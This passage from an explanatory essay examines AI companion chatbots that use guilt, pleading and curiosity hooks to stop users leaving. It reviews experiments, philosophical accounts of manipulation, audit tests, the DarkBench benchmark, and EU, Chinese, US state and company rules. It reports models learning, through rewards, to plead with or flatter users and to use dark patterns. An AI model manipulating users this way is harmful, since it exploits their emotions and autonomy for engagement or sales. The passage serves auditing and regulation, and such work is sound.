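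The experiment also didn't involve guilt. The model mostly learned to approve of what users already wanted, and users might rarely give a thumbs-up to a message meant to make them feel guilty. What a model learns probably depends on what the company rewards. If the company rewarded the model when users kept messaging after saying goodbye, the results with Jessie suggest that it would learn to hint at secrets before it learned to plead. But if guilt worked on only a few lonely users, the 2% result suggests that the model could learn to plead only with them.

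A companion app could also pick the reply it predicts is most likely to keep a user from leaving. The political persuasion experiments described earlier used this method to pick the replies predicted to change people's opinions most.

### Is it addiction?

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) argues that some people become addicted to chatbots through role-play, pretend relationships or an endless search for information. It suggests that when a chatbot refers to "the love that we shared", users get the impression that it has feelings at stake. It also suggests that they come to rely on the chatbot emotionally and so use it more, which deepens the reliance.

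The goodbye experiments are weak evidence that users become addicted, though some people could. Addiction usually means a lasting loss of control over something despite the harm it does. People who stayed for another 26 seconds to be polite to Jessie hadn't lost control, and most of those who kept writing said again that they were leaving.

Companions can also do people good. De Freitas and colleagues began this work after finding in earlier studies that companions made people feel less lonely, and a person who talks to one every day may simply enjoy it. Hours of use don't distinguish that person from someone who wants to stop but feels too guilty to leave. The longest session with Jessie was 25 minutes, but to tell these users apart, researchers would have to follow them for months, ask whether they had tried to cut down, and compare apps that use pleading messages with apps that don't.

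## How can considerate use be told from manipulation, and what do the rules forbid?

Considerate and manipulative replies can use the same forecast of what a user will feel, so the difference lies in how the system acts on it. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but four questions drawn from their accounts can settle most cases, and auditors can turn these into tests. The law draws only some of the same distinctions. The EU AI Act, China's rules on human-like AI services and US state laws on companion chatbots all seem to allow a chatbot to infer from what an adult types that they feel guilty. Washington State will ban chatbots from acting hurt when a user says goodbye, but only for minors and only from January 2027.

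### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In the hospital example, the florist's assistant mentions the mother watching the door and offers a bouquet. By this definition, it manipulates the woman if it has worked out that she feels guilty and uses her guilt to sell her flowers without her realising. The main harm is to her autonomy, because she can't weigh an influence she doesn't know about.

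Guilt trips are a problem for this account because people usually notice them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. Most people would call a companion manipulative if it openly begged a user not to leave. Some philosophers reply that only the intention needs to be hidden. That fits the florist example, since the woman knows the shop wants to sell flowers but may not know why it mentioned her mother's afternoon. It fits nagging less well, because a teenager who pesters a parent for a new phone makes her intention obvious.

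Robert Noggle's 1996 account handles guilt trips better. He argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make hers fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short when someone dwells on things that matter little to her choice. An assistant that tells the woman she abandoned her mother is trying to make her feel guiltier than one missed visit warrants.

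But some tactics work without any faulty belief or feeling. If an AI companion asks a user six times whether she really has to go, she may stay because refusing again is tiresome, and she would be right to find it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection with the examples of nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

Philosophers who take Noggle's approach also disagree about whether manipulators must themselves regard the belief or emotion as faulty, or whether it only has to be faulty in fact. This matters for chatbots because they sometimes say false things, and it is often unclear whether the model represents them as false. An auditor will find the second view easier to apply because it depends on the facts of the case.

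Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator picks whatever method will work and is indifferent to whether it shows the other person good reasons. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he used to call this indifference carelessness, but the word made people think of lazy manipulators, when many are clever planners. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, without caring whether it is true.

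Klenk's account suits machine learning well because an auditor could apply it without knowing what a model believes or intends. Suppose a system drafts four replies and sends the one with the highest predicted chance of a sale. The system is indifferent in Klenk's sense even if every sentence it sends is true, and the company's records would show how it chose the reply.

Klenk's account may also condemn some considerate replies. An assistant might begin with a gentle sentence because it calms people, but calming someone doesn't give her a reason to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem for the broader view that all non-rational influence is manipulation. People dress up for job interviews, and it would be odd to call this manipulation, even though one good suit is poor evidence of what they are like every day. A defender of Klenk could answer that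 a calmer person can better consider her reasons, but it would still be unclear which reasons count. The woman has a moral reason to make amends and a financial reason not to buy flowers, and a message that draws her attention to one may distract her from the other.

### Four questions

None of these accounts covers every case, but together they suggest what to ask about a reply.

- **Do the facts warrant the emotion?** This comes from Noggle's account. It applies to relieving guilt as well as causing it, since a person can feel less guilty than she should. It also leaves room for fair criticism. Making someone feel guilty about a plan may not be manipulative if the plan is seriously wrong.
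- **Would the tactic survive being disclosed?** This comes from the hidden-influence account. The woman doesn't have to enjoy the explanation. She might be embarrassed to hear that the assistant kept a message short in case she was ashamed, but she would probably have no objection to the reason.
- **Whose interest does it serve?** This is a practical substitute for Klenk's test. A company that chooses replies purely for their effect will usually choose an effect that it profits from.
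- **Can the user easily refuse or leave?** This covers pressure, which some philosophers regard as a form of manipulation in its own right. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the example of a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. The doctor doesn't deceive the patient, but makes it awkward to say no.

The table applies these questions to the three replies from the hospital example, assuming that the woman simply forgot and that her mother did wait all afternoon.

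| Question | Drafting an apology | Saying she did nothing wrong | Selling a bouquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the facts warrant the emotion? | Yes | No, it removes guilt she has reason to feel | Yes, up to a point |
| Would it survive disclosure? | Probably | Not if the real reason is that users rate praise highly | Probably not |
| Whose interest does it serve? | Hers and her mother's | Her comfort now, and perhaps the company's ratings | The shop's, and perhaps hers and her mother's |
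| Can she easily refuse or leave? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The apology passes every question. The false reassurance fails even though it puts no pressure on her, so a rule against pressure alone wouldn't cover it. It misleads her whether it is called manipulation or just bad advice, a choice that depends on the dispute over what counts as faulty.

The bouquet is the hard case because the answers conflict. The customer's guilt is reasonable, the delivery time is accurate, she can close the window, and her mother might love the flowers. But she would probably be annoyed to learn that the shop mentioned her mother's afternoon because guilty people buy more.

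A better test than counting the answers is to remove the sentence about her mother watching the door and see what information the woman loses. She would still know that a bouquet ordered within the hour reaches the ward by six, which is all she needs to decide. The sentence tells her nothing new, so its main purpose is to make her feel worse just before she decides. That makes the reply manipulative, though only mildly, since the most it can cost her is the price of some flowers.

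People often say such things to each other. If a nurse told the woman that her mother had watched the door all afternoon, hardly anyone would accuse the nurse of manipulation, even if the nurse hoped she would feel guilty enough to visit. Unlike the shop, the nurse gains nothing, and the visit would repair the harm that the guilt is about. An assistant that used the same sentence to suggest a free phone call would be much closer to the nurse than to the shop.

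Small changes to the bouquet example can also change how we judge it. If the woman had asked the shop for a gift to apologize with, the assistant would be responding to guilt she had brought up herself. If her mother had asked for a quiet day without visitors, the guilt would have no basis. If the button for declining were labeled "No, my mother can wait", the shop would also be making it harder to refuse.

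### Tests an auditor could run

An auditor can check whether a chatbot treats users who feel guilty differently by sending it several versions of the same request. One version might ask for help with a message to a mother in hospital, and another might add that the user forgot to visit yesterday and feels awful. It would be fine for the second reply to be more tender or to suggest an apology, but an advertisement, a deadline or a higher price that appears only in that reply would suggest manipulation.

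Two further versions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the user would say she is tired, so that the auditor could tell whether the system responds to guilt in particular or to any unhappy user. In the other, she would mention the missed visit without naming a feeling. If the offers appear there too, they don't depend on the user saying she feels guilty.

Chatbots give different answers to the same message, so a single comparison is weak evidence. Suppose a shop's assistant recommends a paid extra in 5% of its replies to a neutral message and 10% of its replies to a version that expresses guilt (both figures are invented). An auditor would need about 430 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

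The auditor can test whether users can leave by saying goodbye, declining an offer or asking to cancel, then counting how many more messages it takes before the chatbot stops trying to change the user's mind. The farewell audit described earlier did this once per conversation, after four exchanges. A longer study could run the same test on accounts with months of history, in which the simulated user has sometimes mentioned feeling lonely or guilty. It should record curiosity hooks as well as pleading, since the hooks kept people chatting longer in the experiments.

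Prices are harder to check because companies change them for many reasons. The auditor would need pairs of new accounts that have the same device, location and purchase history and differ only in what the user has told the chatbot. Both accounts would have to request the price at the same moment. The auditor would also need many pairs, because the company might be testing two prices on random customers.

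To test the disclosure question, researchers could show people the same offer and tell half of them why the system made it. If sales fall sharply among those who were told, the tactic probably depended on concealment. But people may be put off simply by learning that a machine has guessed their feelings. The researchers should therefore also disclose the reasoning behind a considerate reply and check whether people object to that as strongly.

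None of these tests shows whether a company trained its chatbot to plead with users or the chatbot picked up the habit from stories. To find out, an auditor would need the company's training rewards and the results of its tests on users, which outsiders rarely see.

### What the benchmarks measure

The best-known benchmark for manipulative design in chatbots is DarkBench, which Esben Kran and colleagues published in 2025. Its 660 prompts cover six kinds of manipulative behaviour, or "dark patterns", including favouring the developer's own products, flattering the user and claiming to be the user's friend. The researchers tested 14 models and found dark patterns in 48% of the replies on average.

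The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so that figure doesn't measure how often models manipulate people in ordinary use. It also includes harmful content, one of the six categories, which needn't manipulate anyone. Other language models judged the replies. DarkBench tests single replies from the underlying models, so it can't capture a companion app that starts pleading after an hour or pleads on its operator's instructions. The 14 models tested are at least a generation old.

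Google DeepMind's 2026 study of harmful manipulation, described earlier, improved on this by measuring changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. It linked appeals to guilt or fear to less change in both, so a benchmark that only counts such appeals could rank less harmful models as more harmful. A test also needs to avoid penalising kindness. FIGS, the sycophancy test described earlier, does this when testing for flattery, and a benchmark for guilt could do the same by including cases in which a good reply should mention the harm the user has done.

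No benchmark seems to vary only the user's feelings and measure whether the offers change. Researchers could build one from the paired requests described above.

### What the rules restrict

A rule could restrict when a company infers a user's feelings, restrict the tactics it bases on those inferences, or only require disclosure. The table compares the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Inferring feelings | Tactics | Disclosure |
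|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Banned at work and in education, probably only from biometric data | Manipulation banned if it is likely to cause significant harm | Users must be able to tell it is AI |
| China's interim measures | Required when emotions become extreme | Manipulation and obstructing exit banned | Required, with reminders |
| Hawaii | Required for suicidal users | Discouraging known minors from leaving banned | Required |
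| New York and California's SB 243 | Required for suicidal users | No general ban on manipulation | Required |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Required for suicidal users | Simulated guilt and distress restricted for minors | Required |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rules | Allowed | Manipulation barred | Honesty about being AI |

No rule in the table stops a shop's chatbot from using what an adult customer types to infer that she feels guilty, although general privacy law may limit what the shop does with that information. This is defensible, because a chatbot needs the same inference to reply considerately, and it couldn't recognise someone in danger if it couldn't infer feelings. Without such a rule, preventing manipulation depends mostly on the restrictions on tactics.

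### The European Union

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

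The florist's message would almost certainly be legal under this article, since an unwanted bouquet isn't significant harm. A companion app that used guilt to drain a lonely person's savings might well be illegal. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, so it doesn't cover vulnerability due to guilt alone.

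Article 5 also bans the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work and in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that infers emotions or intentions from such data, which includes a person's face or voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the ban likewise covers only inferences from biometric data. For example, it applies to inferring emotion from the way someone types, but not from the text they write.

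So an employer's chatbot is probably allowed to infer from the wording of an employee's messages that she feels ashamed of a mistake, but it may not infer this from her voice. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the ban more broadly. The distinction looks odd from the employee's point of view, because she is no better off if her employer learns of her shame from her words rather than her voice. People's words also tend to reveal more about their feelings than their expressions do, according to the research on empathic accuracy.

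### China

China's rules go further on tactics. The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that simulate a person's character and communication style and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. According to the full Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful rights and interests. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) translates the term for manipulation as "emotional manipulation". Providers also may not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer.

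Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, including by typing a keyword, and forbids it from delaying her by continuing the conversation. The rule applies to adults too, and it covers the curiosity hook as well as the guilt appeal because it doesn't depend on which feeling the message appeals to.

Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to control users' psychology, get them addicted or replace their social lives. This comes closer to Klenk's account than the other laws do, because it concerns the purpose behind the replies. If regulators enforced it against a company that trained its chatbot to maximise session length, they could act before anyone had proved that a particular message did harm.

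The measures also require a provider that finds a user in extreme emotional distress to respond promptly with calming messages and encourage her to seek help. If her life is in danger, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact. Providers can't share conversations with third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the rights holder has clearly agreed, which could make it harder to sell advertisers information about a user's guilt.

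The measures have two large gaps. They exempt customer service and work assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, as Just Security also notes, so they probably wouldn't cover the florist's chatbot. The fines are also small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed. For a large company, the more serious threat is that regulators can order it to stop offering the service.

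### US states

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the 12 state companion bot laws passed by September. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except New York's and Rhode Island's also have protections for minors, which generally include measures against emotional manipulation.

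Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot does little to prevent guilt. New York requires chatbots to repeat this disclosure every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it doesn't stop them responding socially. The goodbye experiments support her claim, since participants were polite to a companion they knew was software.

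California's first companion law, SB 243, also relies mainly on disclosure. Its requirements include a suicide protocol and, for minors, break reminders and a bar on sexually explicit material (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). It lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement found in Washington and Oregon (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law on 10 September 2026. Lecher reports that it will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

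Hawaii has the strictest rule on goodbyes of the three states whose laws were in effect by September. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act* (2026) bars operators from letting a companion produce outputs that "discourage disengagement" when they know, or are reasonably certain, that the user is a minor. The wording covers guilt, curiosity and any other way of keeping a child in the conversation. The act took effect when the governor signed it on 14 July 2026.

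However, Hawaii's Act counts a chatbot as a companion only if it remembers past conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A company could argue that its chatbot isn't a companion because it never raises feelings first. Users can't sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on the state.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) describes the guilt tactic in more detail. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a minor wants to end a conversation, use the app less or delete an account. The restrictions also cover presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Washington's and Oregon's laws both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join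 California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Read literally, Washington's clause concerns feelings that the chatbot pretends to have, so it clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!" "You're leaving already?" can make a child feel guilty without the chatbot claiming to feel anything, so regulators would have to rely on another clause, which restricts statements designed to discourage breaks. That clause might also cover a promise of one more secret.

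Colorado's law, also due in 2027, requires reasonable measures against "optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence" when the user is a minor. Tobey and colleagues report that the state's attorney general proposed rules in August for judging compliance. The attorney general would consider, among other factors, how well a company had tested and monitored its chatbot and documented the results. If the final rules keep this provision, companies will have a reason to run audits like those described above on their own products.

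### The companies' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has tests similar to two of the four questions. It allows Claude to appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Businesses building on Claude also can't direct it to manipulate users against their own interests, for instance by exploiting their emotions or creating false urgency. Under these rules, Claude should refuse to write the florist's line about the mother if the line's only purpose is to sell flowers.

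OpenAI's Model Spec bars the assistant from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, including through psychological manipulation or hiding relevant facts. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to other people, which tells the assistant to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

These rules cover adults and don't require proof of significant harm, so as written they are stricter than most of the laws. But each company can change its rules at any time, and training doesn't guarantee that a model follows them. One example is the ChatGPT reply described earlier that led a student to ask what was worrying it. The maker of a companion app can also avoid both sets of rules by building on another company's open model.
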